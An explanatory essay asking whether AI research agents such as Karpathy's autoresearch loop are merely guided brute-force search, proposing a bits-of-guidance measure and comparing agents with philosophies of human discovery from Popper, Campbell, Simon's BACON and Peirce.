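# Is automated AI research just guided brute-force search? How it compares with human scientific method

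## What research agents do, and the charge that they only search

A research agent is an AI system that proposes experiments, runs them and uses the results to choose the next ones. Nearly all current agents run on a language model, a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write prose and computer code. Developers then use reinforcement learning (trial and error for a numerical reward) to improve these models at mathematics and coding, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues describe in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). Engineers use research agents to speed up software and improve the training of other AI models. A few agents also write scientific papers.

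These agents make a great many attempts. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports about 10,000 training runs by two coding agents in two weeks. A machine that tries enough things will eventually find something, even if it understands nothing, and critics say that automated research is just this kind of brute force with some steering. Others reply that human scientists also guess and test, and that a machine might learn to guess better than they do.

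### The autoresearch loop

Much of the argument has been about a tiny program, Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026). Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, released it in March. The program gives a coding agent a small setup for training a language model on a single graphics processor (GPU) and lets the agent experiment overnight. The agent may not change `prepare.py`, which supplies the training text and the code that scores a finished model. It may change anything in `train.py`, including the model's design, the amount of text per step, and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, during training). The human researcher edits only `program.md`, which contains plain-English instructions for the agent.

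In each round of the loop, the agent reads the code and the history of its earlier attempts, makes a change to `train.py` and starts a training run. The run stops after five minutes, whatever the change, and the scoring code then tests the model. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it in the next round; otherwise it restores the old version. That makes about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. Each experiment goes into git, a tool for storing successive versions of code, and Schmid (2026), in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, points out that this history serves as the agent's memory.

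The score is validation bits per byte. Training data is the text that the model learns from; validation data is other text, set aside for scoring. The model works through the validation text and at each point assigns a probability to what actually comes next. For B bytes of text, cut into pieces t₁, t₂ and so on, the score is

−(1/B) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | everything before tᵢ)

and lower is better. A score of 1 means that the model gives the right continuation a probability of one half per byte, on (geometric) average. VentureBeat reported an overnight run of 126 experiments that brought the score down from 0.9979 to 0.9697, which works out as a rise in that probability from 50.1% to 51.1%. When a user asked whether anyone would notice such a difference, Karpathy answered that these were "real and substantial gains" in performance for the computing spent.

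The better-known result came from a longer run. Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026) reports that Karpathy left an agent going for two days, in which it ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that helped, or about one in 35. Karpathy then moved the changes from the small 12-layer model to a 24-layer one. He tracks such gains on the public *Leaderboard* of nanochat, the training project he cut down to make autoresearch. The leaderboard records how long eight GPUs need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of 22 tests. The time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%.

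The speed-up looks real, although training involves some randomness. When Karpathy repeated the previous record seven times, the test scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, on either side of GPT-2's 0.2565. But the new version averaged 0.269 over five runs, compared with 0.257 for the old one, and it trained on less text. The 22 tests also measure something other than bits per byte, the quantity that the public version of the loop minimizes.

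Single steps deserve less trust. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion that simonpure opened noticed that one of the "improvements" in Karpathy's first published progress chart was a change of random seed from 42 to 137. The seed is an arbitrary number that fixes the random starting point of a training run. Researchers learn nothing from changing it, but the loop kept the change because it lowered the score, and lower is better. Over hundreds of rounds, the changes that the loop keeps can also come to fit the quirks of one validation text. The usual protection is held-out data, which is kept out of the search and used only to test the final claim. Schmid treats the whole method as depending on this.

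### Search space, proposer, evaluator

The search space is the set of all candidates a search could try. In autoresearch, that is every possible version of `train.py`. The proposer suggests the next candidate, and here it is the language model. The evaluator is the test or score that measures how good a candidate is, here a five-minute run and its bits per byte.

Brute-force search means trying candidates from a list or at random, without using any knowledge of which are more likely to succeed. It quickly becomes too slow as the number of candidates grows. Ten settings with ten possible values each make ten billion combinations, and a machine testing 12 an hour would need about 95,000 years to try them all. Guided search uses knowledge or earlier results to choose the next candidate.

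The keep-or-discard rule requires no intelligence. The loop would still run if the edits were random instead of written by a language model, and it would occasionally keep one. So if autoresearch is more than brute force, the difference must come from the model that proposes the edits.

People set the limits of the search space, and those limits matter a good deal. The largest gain on nanochat's leaderboard in early 2026, from 2.76 hours to 2.02, came mainly from switching to a different training dataset, which a human contributor had found. The public version of autoresearch could not have made that discovery, because the dataset is chosen in the file the agent may not edit.

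Other research agents arrange the same parts differently. Evolutionary code search systems, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, keep a population of programs and have a language model rewrite the better ones, so an approach that lags at first can still lead to the best program later. The AI Scientist, described in the Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026), starts from a broad topic, chooses its own research question, follows several experimental branches and writes a paper, which an automated reviewer then grades. Its developers submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But the automated reviewer is much less reliable than a validation score. It predicted real acceptance decisions with 69% accuracy (giving accepted and rejected papers equal weight), which is about how well human reviewers agree with one another.

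The simple loop also works outside AI research. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant of it on Liquid, the company's 20-year-old software for building web pages. After about 120 experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on its benchmarks. Willison (2026) thinks the effort would have been impossible without Liquid's 974 existing tests, which catch changes that break something.

### The charge of reinventing AutoML

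AutoML (automated machine learning) is a family of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to choose a model's design and tune its hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings fixed before training starts, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). AutoML also runs in a loop, trying a setting, scoring it and then trying another. Kahn records the complaint that Karpathy had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML. Karpathy replied that one older AutoML technique, neural architecture search, was "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and has access to the internet.

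Those three advantages are not equally good replies, because plenty of AutoML methods also learn from previous experiments. Bayesian optimization, a standard method, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the settings to try next. A commenter in simonpure's thread asked how autoresearch would compare with this method, given the same number of five-minute runs. Karpathy replied that an agent works in sequence and can home in on a good value, whereas the usual "sweep" wastes computing time on parallel trials. He is right about sweeps, but Bayesian optimization can also home in on a good value.

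The ability to write arbitrary code is a real difference between an agent and a tuner. Schmid lists what the agent found in its two days on nanochat. Some of it was ordinary tuning of the optimizer and the starting weights, but some was closer to repair. The model's attention mechanism, which decides how much weight each earlier word gets, had a component that lacked a multiplier, so the model spread its attention too thinly. A tuner could not have added the multiplier, because it only adjusts settings that already exist. But a bigger search space is no advantage in itself, and it makes blind search hopeless because nearly every random edit to a program breaks it. The freedom to write any code helps only if the agent has some idea of what code is worth writing, so Karpathy's reply rests mostly on the knowledge the language model brings from its training and reading.

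Karpathy conceded in the same thread that, despite that freedom, many of the agent's changes seemed to be adjustments to existing hyperparameters when it was given no special prompting. He found the model "unwilling to creatively pursue a research direction", and attributed this half to the model's abilities and half to the skill of the people prompting it.

The dispute resumed on 19 March in the discussion of hopechong's *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch* (2026). One commenter wrote that the trend "boils down to reinventing hyper-parameter tuning", and Karpathy called this wrong and short-sighted. Pressed for examples, he described a second round of experiments that had cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65. Some of the gain came from new components in the model's architecture, which no tuner of existing settings would have added. But he had told the agent to look for inspiration in modded-nanogpt,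 a competition to train a small model as fast as possible. His example is therefore a decent answer to the charge of mere tuning, but much weaker evidence that the agent has ideas of its own.

### Three questions in one

Another commenter in that discussion compared the agent to a chimpanzee with a power drill and called it "brute-force search, but guided". One person replied that human research is also brute force, but with a more efficient way of choosing what to try, and that AI companies can train their models for that skill and will probably overtake people soon. Another objected that human research has a creative side that a model trained to imitate its data cannot have. One reader asked how brute-force search with guidance differs from plain guided search.

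That last complaint is fair, because the phrase contradicts itself on the definitions above. People who use it seem to be making up to three different accusations: that the agent searches blindly, that it does something different in kind from what a scientist does, and that it will never be as efficient as one. One of these can be true while another is false. An agent might be far from blind and still need fifty times as many experiments as a good researcher, and a crude search might beat every researcher on problems where a trial costs a few cents.

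Whether an agent searches blindly is the easiest of these to test. Researchers can keep the search space, evaluator and budget the same, replace the language model with random draws, and measure how much worse the results get. Bayesian optimization is a stronger baseline, and researchers have since run such comparisons on autoresearch itself. It also helps to hide earlier results from the agent in some runs. If it does just as well without them, its guidance comes from what it already knew, not from the experiments.

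No score can settle whether the agent differs in kind from a scientist. The answer depends first on what scientists do, and some scholars hold that all science is a form of search. It then depends on whether the logs show the agent committing to a prediction before a run, choosing experiments that could prove the prediction wrong, and dropping the idea when they do. It also matters whether the ideas are new. Dharna and colleagues describe an ongoing debate over whether trained models can produce new knowledge or only fill in the gaps between things they have already seen. Someone also has to pick the question and build the evaluator, and in autoresearch Karpathy did both. The blogger jojoml thinks the hard part of that job is turning a question that would take a large experiment to test into a small, quick experiment whose results still hold at full size.

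To test whether agents can become more efficient than scientists, human experts and agents would have to attempt the same tasks on the same budget, repeatedly as new models come out. The result can depend on how the budget is measured. If an agent makes 700 attempts while a person has time for 30, the agent may well achieve more in the same time and still get less out of each experiment. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports that Karpathy tells researchers to take themselves out of the loop only where an objective measure of success exists. A five-minute training run meets that condition about as well as anything in science does, so the evidence also has to come from fields where a single test takes months and its result is open to argument.

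## Measuring how much a search is guided

Searches range from brute force, or blind search, to search in which the first candidate always works. Real systems, from chess programs that check millions of positions to research agents that rewrite training code, fall somewhere between, and basic probability is enough to estimate where.

### Guidance in bits

Let p₀ be the chance that a single blind trial succeeds. The average number of blind trials needed for a success is then 1/p₀, just as a die takes six throws on average to show a six. Let p be the chance per trial for the search under test, which needs 1/p trials on average. Its guidance is

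log₂(p / p₀) bits

and each bit halves the expected number of trials. A search with zero bits does no better than a blind one, and a search that keeps looking in the wrong places scores below zero. The most that any search can have is log₂(1/p₀) bits, which means that it never misses.

A well-guided search can still need many trials. If only one candidate in ten billion is good, guidance can range from 0 to about 33 bits. A search with 20 bits would need about a million times fewer trials than a blind one, but that is still about 9,500. A search with a respectable success rate may also have had little guidance, because random changes might have succeeded nearly as often. About one in 35 of the changes in Karpathy's two-day run helped. If one random edit in 70 would also have helped, the agent had one bit of guidance, but if only one in 35,000 would have, it had about ten.

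A lucky search can also look guided. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, describe a machine that has to find a secret string of bits by trial. If the string has 20 bits, the machine can guess the first ten at random and then work through the 1,024 ways of completing them. A successful run is about a thousand times shorter than a full search, but only one run in 1,024 succeeds, so the total work is the same. Any estimate of p therefore has to include the failed runs.

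The chance p also changes during a run. An agent that learns gets better at guessing, but each improvement it keeps makes the next one harder to find. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proposed a running comparison with random search that accounts for both effects. Each time the agent beats its best score, the комparison uses the number of trials since its previous improvement and the number a random search would have needed. The random search's number is 1/z on average, where z is the fraction of all candidates that beat the old best. The guidance at that stage of the run is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the random search's number to the agent's. If some trials take much longer than others, computing time is a better unit than trials.

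### How one result can be worth 11 bits or 2.6

One example is the space of 108,000 candidates in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), where agents designed systems to detect collisions in dashcam video. Each candidate combines one of six backbones (ready-made networks that turn video frames into numbers) with choices for seven other parts and settings, giving 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 108,000 combinations.

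Suppose exactly one candidate is good and an agent finds it within 50 trials. Then p₀ is 1/108,000, p is about 1/50, and the guidance is log₂(2,160), or about 11 bits. A blind search would find the candidate in only one of every 2,160 runs of 50 trials, so the agent looks impressive.

If only the backbone matters and one of the six is right, a blind pick has a 1/6 chance of being right, so even an agent that always picks correctly shows at most log₂(6), or about 2.6, bits of guidance. The chance that fifty blind trials would all miss the right backbone is about 1 in 9,000. All of Li's top 100 results used the same backbone, so this smaller figure of 2.6 bits may be more accurate, depending on how good a result must be to count as a success.

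A single success is also weak evidence for any figure. If the search found the good candidate on trial 50, a 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 14. In the 108,000-candidate case, that range corresponds to 6 to 13 bits.

The choice of search space matters as much as the definition of success. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ ways to type a line of 50 characters, so a language model that writes the one right line on the first attempt has 332 bits of guidance over random typing. Most of that guidance is spelling and grammar. A fairer baseline for a research agent is a random choice among code changes that run.

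A small search space can hide guidance that a person supplied. Suppose the six backbones were shortlisted from 600 published networks, only one of which was right. The person who kept the right network on the shortlist contributed log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, and left the agent at most 2.6 bits. The formula also gives no answer when blind draws from the list could not have produced the result. Li's agents, for example, proposed joining three backbones together, which was not a listed option, so p₀ is zero.

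### Levin's universal search

A shortlist is a crude form of guidance because each candidate is either in or out. A prior is more flexible because it gives every candidate a weight before the search starts, with the weights adding up to no more than one. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a general way to search with any prior, now usually called Levin search.

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes the procedure. The candidates are computer programs, and each program q has a weight P(q). The search starts with a small time limit T and runs each program for at most P(q) × T steps, including the time to check its answer, so a program with twice the weight gets twice the time. If no program solves the problem, the search doubles T and starts again.

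Suppose a program with weight P solves the problem in t steps. The search finds this solution in the first round where T is at least t/P. Each round takes at most T steps, and T doubles each round, so the whole search takes less than about 4t/P steps. Halving the program's weight doubles this bound.

Levin's own prior favours short programs by halving the weight for every extra bit of length. Finding a 20-bit program that runs in one second therefore takes about 2²⁰ seconds, or 12 days, to within that factor of four. A prior that gave the same program the weight of a 10-bit one would cut this to 17 minutes. That is ten bits of guidance in the sense defined above, with the two weights in place of p and p₀.

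Levin search needs no insight into the problem, yet it is slower than the best program only by a factor that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. But for a program of 500 bits, about 60 characters of code, that factor is around 2⁵⁰⁰, so practical use depends on having a better prior.

Achille and Soatto treat a language model as such a prior. If ℓ(h) is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to a solution h, and ℓ(h|D) is the same quantity after the model has learned from data D, then the data make the search faster by

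ℓ(h) − ℓ(h|D) bits

Past data help a search only to the extent that they share information with the solution. A prompt helps in the same way, and ten well-chosen bits of information can make a search about 1,024 times shorter. Achille and Soatto warn that a model with unlimited computing power could solve every checkable problem by exhaustive trial and learn nothing that carries over to the next one. They recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation, because accuracy alone does not distinguish such a model from a well-guided one.

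Schmidhuber measured a gain of this kind. His program first learned to write strings of ones followed by equally many twos. It then looked for a general solution to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Solving the puzzle with 30 disks takes over a billion moves. Reusing code from the easier task sped up part of the search by a factor of 1,000, or about ten bits. But Schmidhuber had chosen the easier task and put it first.

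People seem to have very good priors. Levin notes in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that humans proved the theorem with brains that evolved for jumping in trees. He suspects that human brains contain an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing, though he calls this "just a feeling".

### No free lunch

A prior that speeds up one search slows down another, and Wolpert and Macready proved that the gains and losses cancel over all possible problems. In their theorem, an objective assigns each of a finite set of candidates a score from a finite set, and a search method is any rule that uses the results so far to choose the next untried candidate. Every search method, including random search, performs equally well when averaged over all possible objectives with equal weight on each.

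To see why, suppose candidates A, B and C can each score 0 or 1, which makes eight possible objectives. If A scores 1, four objectives remain. B scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, and so does C, so A's result doesn't help in choosing between B and C. With more candidates, earlier results are just as unhelpful at every step. Averaged over all possible objectives, a method that moves toward worse scores therefore finds the best candidate as quickly as one that moves toward better scores.

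*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* proves a related result about bias, which is how much better or worse than blind search a method does on a given target. A method's biases sum to zero over all targets of a given size. Guidance therefore always rests on an assumption about the problem. In Wolpert and Macready's terms, a method does well when it is "aligned" with the problems it is used on.

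Guidance is still possible, because nobody has to solve an average of all possible problems. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weighting as a tool for proving theorems and does not recommend it as a belief about the world, which would be a strange one to hold. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) points out that equal weighting puts nearly all the weight on objectives that are close to random. If each of 108,000 candidates simply works or fails, there are 2¹⁰⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible objectives, and fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ of them can be described in 1,000 bits or less. Neural network training is much more orderly than a typical one of these objectives. For example, a learning rate slightly above a good one is usually good too.

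Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely objectives if and only if every reshuffling of the scores among the candidates produces another objective in the set. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, reshuffling the scores of a thousand learning rates would scatter the good ones among the bad, and real networks don't behave that way. For objectives defined on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem fails in all but a few extreme cases.

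Wolpert stresses that a method must match the particular structure of the problem, and that all methods again perform equally well when averaged over all possible kinds of structure. So one can't cite the theorem against research agents or the orderliness of nature in their favor. Trials on real problems are needed to show whether an agent's assumptions fit.

Wolpert applies the same reasoning to people. He treats a scientist as a rule that turns data into theories. If one scientist's theories predict the results of new experiments better than another's in some possible universes, the other's predict better in the rest. Like machines, human researchers therefore need assumptions that suit this universe.

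### Who or what supplied the guidance

Some of an agent's guidance is knowledge it had before the search. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) separates out this knowledge by treating the proposals a model makes before it has seen any result as its prior. Later proposals take the results into account.

The agent may also learn during the search. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from repeated sampling, where results only decide which finished candidate to keep. It proposes a test that holds the proposer, task, evaluator and budget fixed and varies only whether results guide the next trial. The idea comes from fuzz testing, in which engineers feed a program altered inputs to expose bugs. In one comparison cited in the paper, random alterations satisfied 77.4% of a program's branch conditions (the tests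 that decide which code runs next), while a method that used earlier results to choose its alterations satisfied 97.0% from the same starting inputs.

The rest comes from choices people made in setting up the search, and the score is the easiest to overlook. Twenty on-off switches have about a million combinations. If the score shows only whether all 20 are right, a search without prior knowledge can do no better than try the combinations one by one. If the score counts the correct switches, flipping them one at a time and keeping each improvement takes at most 21 trials. That is nearly 16 bits of guidance, even though the procedure uses no prior knowledge of the switches, and much of the credit belongs to whoever designed the score. People also write the prompt, which can include hints such as Karpathy's advice to look at modded-nanogpt.

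The total number of bits does not indicate who supplied them. Achille and Soatto note that training data, prompts and retrieved documents all have the same mathematical effect of making the solution more probable. Control runs can separate these contributions, which add up because bits are logarithms. The figures in this procedure are invented.

1. Before looking at any results, write down what counts as success and what a trial costs.
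2. To credit the setup, estimate the blind chance in the widest space that a researcher might reasonably have started from, then measure it in the space that the agent received. If it rises from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 4,000, people supplied 4 bits by narrowing the space.
3. To credit prior knowledge, hide all earlier results from the agent and restore the starting code before each trial. If it succeeds once in 250 trials, its knowledge is worth another 4 bits. Repeat this without the hints in the prompt, and credit any difference to the person who wrote them.
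4. To credit learning, let the agent see its results and build on them. If it now needs 60 trials on average instead of 250, that adds about 2 bits. Try random edits with the same keep-or-discard rule as well, because any gain they make over blind draws comes from the rule and the score.
5. Repeat every kind of run and report a range. An agent that knows more can also learn more from each result, so adding the sources in a different order may change the split.

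## Whether human science is itself a search

The same accounting in bits works for human scientists, provided that their work is a search. Many twentieth-century writers on science thought it was, though they disagreed about how blind the search is. Others held that at least some science is a different kind of activity that guessing and testing could never reproduce.

### Conjectures, blind variation and heuristics

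The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists guess a theory first and then try to prove it wrong, rather than working it out from observations. In a 1953 lecture, he recalled telling students to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they saw. The students asked what he wanted them to observe. His point was that nobody knows what is worth writing down without a question or an expectation. Popper counted a guess as scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. For example, Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have shown a different amount.

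Popper later wrote that knowledge grows in the same way from the amoeba to Einstein, by trial and the elimination of error. The difference is that Einstein looks for his errors on purpose and can drop a bad theory, whereas the amoeba dies of its mistake. Popper wrote a great deal about the evaluator but almost nothing about the proposer. He thought that how people come up with ideas was a matter for psychology, and that logic had no bearing on it.

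In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell turned trial and error into a general theory, which he called blind variation and selective retention. Something produces variations, a test selects among them, and a memory keeps the winners. In autoresearch, the edits are the variations, the five-minute runs are the test, and the git history is the memory. Campbell thought variation had to be blind, because going beyond existing knowledge means acting without it. *Without Miracles* quotes his phrase for this, "fumbling in the dark".

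Here, a search can be "blind" without being random. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is blind because it points in each direction whether or not a plane is there. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, Simonton (2022) admits to having confused the two words for years while promoting the theory.

Simonton has since put a number on blindness. An idea's sightedness is the product of three quantities between 0 and 1: how readily the person thought of it, how useful it turned out to be, and how far the person knew that in advance. Its creativity is

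(1 − readiness) × usefulness × (1 − foreknowledge)

In Simonton's example, an idea with a readiness of 0.1, a usefulness of 0.9 and a foreknowledge of 0.5 has a creativity of about 0.41 and a sightedness of 0.045. An idea that comes at once and is certain to work has a creativity of 0 and a sightedness of 1. So creative ideas are mostly blind by definition, as Simonton acknowledges, and the formula can't show how many ideas a scientist has to try.

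Simonton's measure also can't show that science is brute force, because it measures how far an idea is from certainty, while guidance in bits measures how far a search is from chance. Suppose that one in 100 of a chemist's ideas works, compared with one in a million random ones. The chemist doesn't know which idea will work, so each is largely a guess. But the chemist's ideas are still 10,000 times more likely to work than random ones, which amounts to about 13 bits of guidance.

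One version of the theory predicts, in Simonton's "equal-odds rule", that the share of a person's works that succeed does not depend on how many works the person produces. If so, prolific scientists have more successes because they make more attempts, not because they guess better. Several studies have challenged the rule. Simonton now regards it as a distortion of Campbell, who was writing about trial ideas inside one person's head, not finished works.

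Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, wanted to know how people solve problems without trying every possibility. They described a problem as a space of possible states, with a starting point, a goal and a set of permitted moves. People search this space using heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but don't guarantee a solution. Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist program searched for proofs in symbolic logic. They compared it with an imagined blind search that would list every possible proof. They called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys at typewriters would eventually reproduce all the museum's books.

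One of the program's heuristics kept any step that made a formula more similar to the theorem it was trying to prove. *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* (2020) quotes Campbell's response that such heuristics are "partial truths" that somebody has already learned. They narrow the search, but what remains still needs blind trials. Campbell also pointed out that the program could not find a roundabout proof whose first step made the formula less similar. Autoresearch has the same weakness because it discards every change that fails to improve the score.

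Simon (1973) opens *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* by pointing out that Popper, despite the title of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, denies early in the book that discovery has a logic. Simon agreed that no method can guarantee a theory that will hold for future observations. But finding a pattern in existing data is a separate task, and some methods do it in fewer steps than others. Given the letters ABMCDMEFM, a person could try out rules at random, but would find the pattern much faster by noticing that M fills every third place and that the other letters run through the alphabet. Simon's logic of discovery is a set of standards for finding such patterns efficiently. The prediction that the tenth letter will be G still needs Popper's kind of test. Simon and Popper disagreed less than it seems, because Popper had ruled out a method that always works and Simon's methods sometimes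 fail.

Simon's work led philosophers to study discovery again, according to Downes's *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*. Late in life, Simon stated his thesis most boldly: "the processes of discovery are just applications of the processes of problem solving" (quoted in Mind Hacks, *The scientist as problem solver*, 2015).

The psychologists David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar thought that scientists search two spaces at once, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), they taught students to program BigTrak, a toy tank with a keypad, and then asked them to work out what its RPT key did. "RPT 3" repeated the last three steps once, but many students guessed that it would repeat something three times. Some students, whom Klahr and Dunbar called Theorists, found the right idea by thinking of other things the number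 might mean. The Experimenters kept running programs until they saw a pattern, often with no hypothesis in mind, and needed about twice as many experiments.

The two spaces are hard to tell apart in autoresearch, where one edit is both the idea and the experiment.

### How BACON reached Kepler's third law

Simon and his colleagues also built programs to make discoveries. The best known is BACON, which Pat Langley began in the 1970s. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, places it at the start of the history that leads to today's research agents. BACON looks for numerical laws, and its core is three heuristics:

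- If a quantity has the same value in every case, report it as a law.
- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one quantity rises while another falls, compute their product.

In 1619 Kepler published his third law, that the square of a planet's period (the time it takes to go round the sun) is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. Three imaginary planets that obey the law exactly can serve as an example, with D for distance and P for period.

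| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON computes their ratio, D/P, which falls. Since D rises while D/P falls, the program multiplies them and gets D²/P, which rises. Now D/P falls while D²/P rises, so it multiplies those two. The result, D³/P², is 1 for every planet, and BACON reports the law.

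BACON had only a small advantage over blind search on this problem. Suppose the candidates are all formulas that multiply a power of D by a power of P, with whole-number exponents from −3 to 3. Leaving out the case where both exponents are zero, there are 48. Only D³/P² and its inverse stay constant, so a blind draw succeeds one time in 24. BACON succeeded on its third formula, an advantage of log₂(24/3), or 3 bits. A computer could try all 48 in an instant. The heuristics save more work when there are more quantities to combine.

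BACON also found the law in seventeenth-century figures for the moons of Jupiter. Real measurements never repeat exactly, so its makers had to program it to treat values within a few percent of each other as equal.

### Who chose the two columns

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that people had done the hard part before BACON started. The program received two columns of numbers, both relevant. Kepler had to choose distance and period from everything astronomers had recorded or imagined about the planets. He first looked for a rule connecting them in 1596 and found the right one in 1618. Even the distance column depended on a theory, because astronomers could work out the planets' relative distances from observation only after Copernicus had put the sun at the center.

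A rough calculation supports the objection. If Kepler had ten recorded quantities to choose from, there were 45 possible pairs, and picking the right one would be worth log₂(45), or about 5.5 bits. BACON's heuristics were worth 3 bits. The figure of ten is invented, but even with only five quantities, the choice of columns would be worth more than the search that followed.

Simon's side had several replies, including an experiment in which Yulin Qin and Simon gave similar figures to 14 students without saying what the numbers stood for. Four of the students found the law within an hour, which suggests that ordinary problem solving is enough to find the formula. But the result supports the critics equally well, since Kepler took 22 years to find the same law and these students didn't even know they were doing astronomy.

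A better reply is that Kepler also inherited his columns of data. Copernicus supplied the arrangement of the planets, and Tycho Brahe supplied the best measurements. Few discoverers do every part of the work themselves. Simon's group wrote other programs for the other parts. One of them, KEKADA, chose its next experiment by following up surprising results, as the biochemist Hans Krebs had done when he worked out how the body makes urea.

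Simon also argued that people search for a good way to describe a problem, just as they search for its solution. Craig Kaplan and Simon studied this by asking people whether 31 dominoes, each covering two squares, could cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. There are too many arrangements to try them all. But the missing corners have the same color, which leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, and every domino covers one of each, so the dominoes can't cover the board. People took longer to see this on a blank board than on one whose squares were labeled "bread" and "butter" alternately. They were searching for a relevant feature of the board, and an obvious cue shortened the search.

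Some early programs could, to a degree, change the terms of the problems they worked on. *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2023) describes Eurisko, another early discovery program, as a heuristic search that could reconfigure its own search space. But as Jedlička notes, people had written all the logic and rules of these symbolic systems. So Chalmers, French and Hofstadter were right about BACON, though they did not show that choosing the variables is not itself search. Whether a language model can change the terms of a problem is a question for experiment.

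### Peirce on guessing right

Decades before Popper, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that people guess too well for their guesses to be blind. In a 1903 lecture he imagined a physicist who observes something strange in the laboratory. The cause could be anything, even the positions of the planets or a magic word the dowager empress of China spoke a year earlier. Peirce thought there might be trillions of trillions of such hypotheses, and that a physicist still gets close to the right one within a dozen guesses.

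Taken literally, Peirce's figures mean that a physicist succeeds in 12 trials where a blind search would need about 10²⁴, which amounts to 76 bits of guidance. Most of those bits only rule out absurd explanations such as magic words, much as most of a language model's advantage over random typing comes from spelling. If only 10,000 of the hypotheses would seem worth considering to another physicist, succeeding within a dozen guesses takes about 10 bits of guidance, which is still a lot. Peirce also counted only the physicists who succeeded, so the true figure is lower.

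Peirce's explanation was instinct. He thought the human mind had evolved in step with nature and had a feel for its laws, as a newly hatched chick knows what to peck at. Campbell could accept this, because evolution is blind variation and selective retention. Principia Cybernetica's *The Principle of Blind Variation* extends the point to everything people know. A practical person doesn't try things at random, but the knowledge that guides them came from earlier trial and error. On this view, human science is well guided now because ancestors, teachers and past experimenters have already made the blind trials. Christophe Heintz thinks an evolutionary account of science is worth having, but criticizes Campbell for assuming that science works by blind variation.

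Instinct can't be the whole explanation either. Being right about quarks gave our ancestors no evolutionary advantage, so a physicist's intuition about them must come mostly from training. Much of that training material is written down, so a language model can learn from it too.

Peirce's argument therefore weakens the case for calling research agents brute force on the ground that human science is something better. If people's guidance comes from a prior, an agent with a good enough prior has the same kind of guidance, and the remaining question is how much guidance it has compared with people.

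### Is some science different in kind?

Peirce called the reasoning that leads to a hypothesis "abduction". Someone observes a surprising fact, sees that it would be expected if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. Norwood Russell Hanson revived the idea in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), against Popper's view that logic doesn't apply to how people come up with theories. Hanson's main example was Kepler's work on Mars. The planet's positions fell inside the circular orbit Kepler had assumed, so he had good reason to look for some kind of oval before he thought of the ellipse.

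Abduction describes a great deal of the reasoning in research, and in medicine and car repair too. But its middle step already contains the hypothesis H, so the scientist must have thought of H before the reasoning can start. The pattern explains why H deserves a test, but it doesn't explain where H came from. The Mars case explains more of that, because the data there pointed to a type of answer, but this is still guided search. Hanson had a good case against Popper, and Simon took Hanson's side.

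Some people have since argued that abduction is a barrier for machines. According to *Do It Like Darwin*, Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that new axioms require contact with the physical world, which language models lack. *Do It Like Darwin* replies that Darwin could have worked out natural selection from published geology and animal breeders' records. A commenter objected that Darwin collected much of his evidence himself on the voyage of the *Beagle*. Even if Zahavy is right, the barrier would be a lack of senses and instruments, which engineers can supply.

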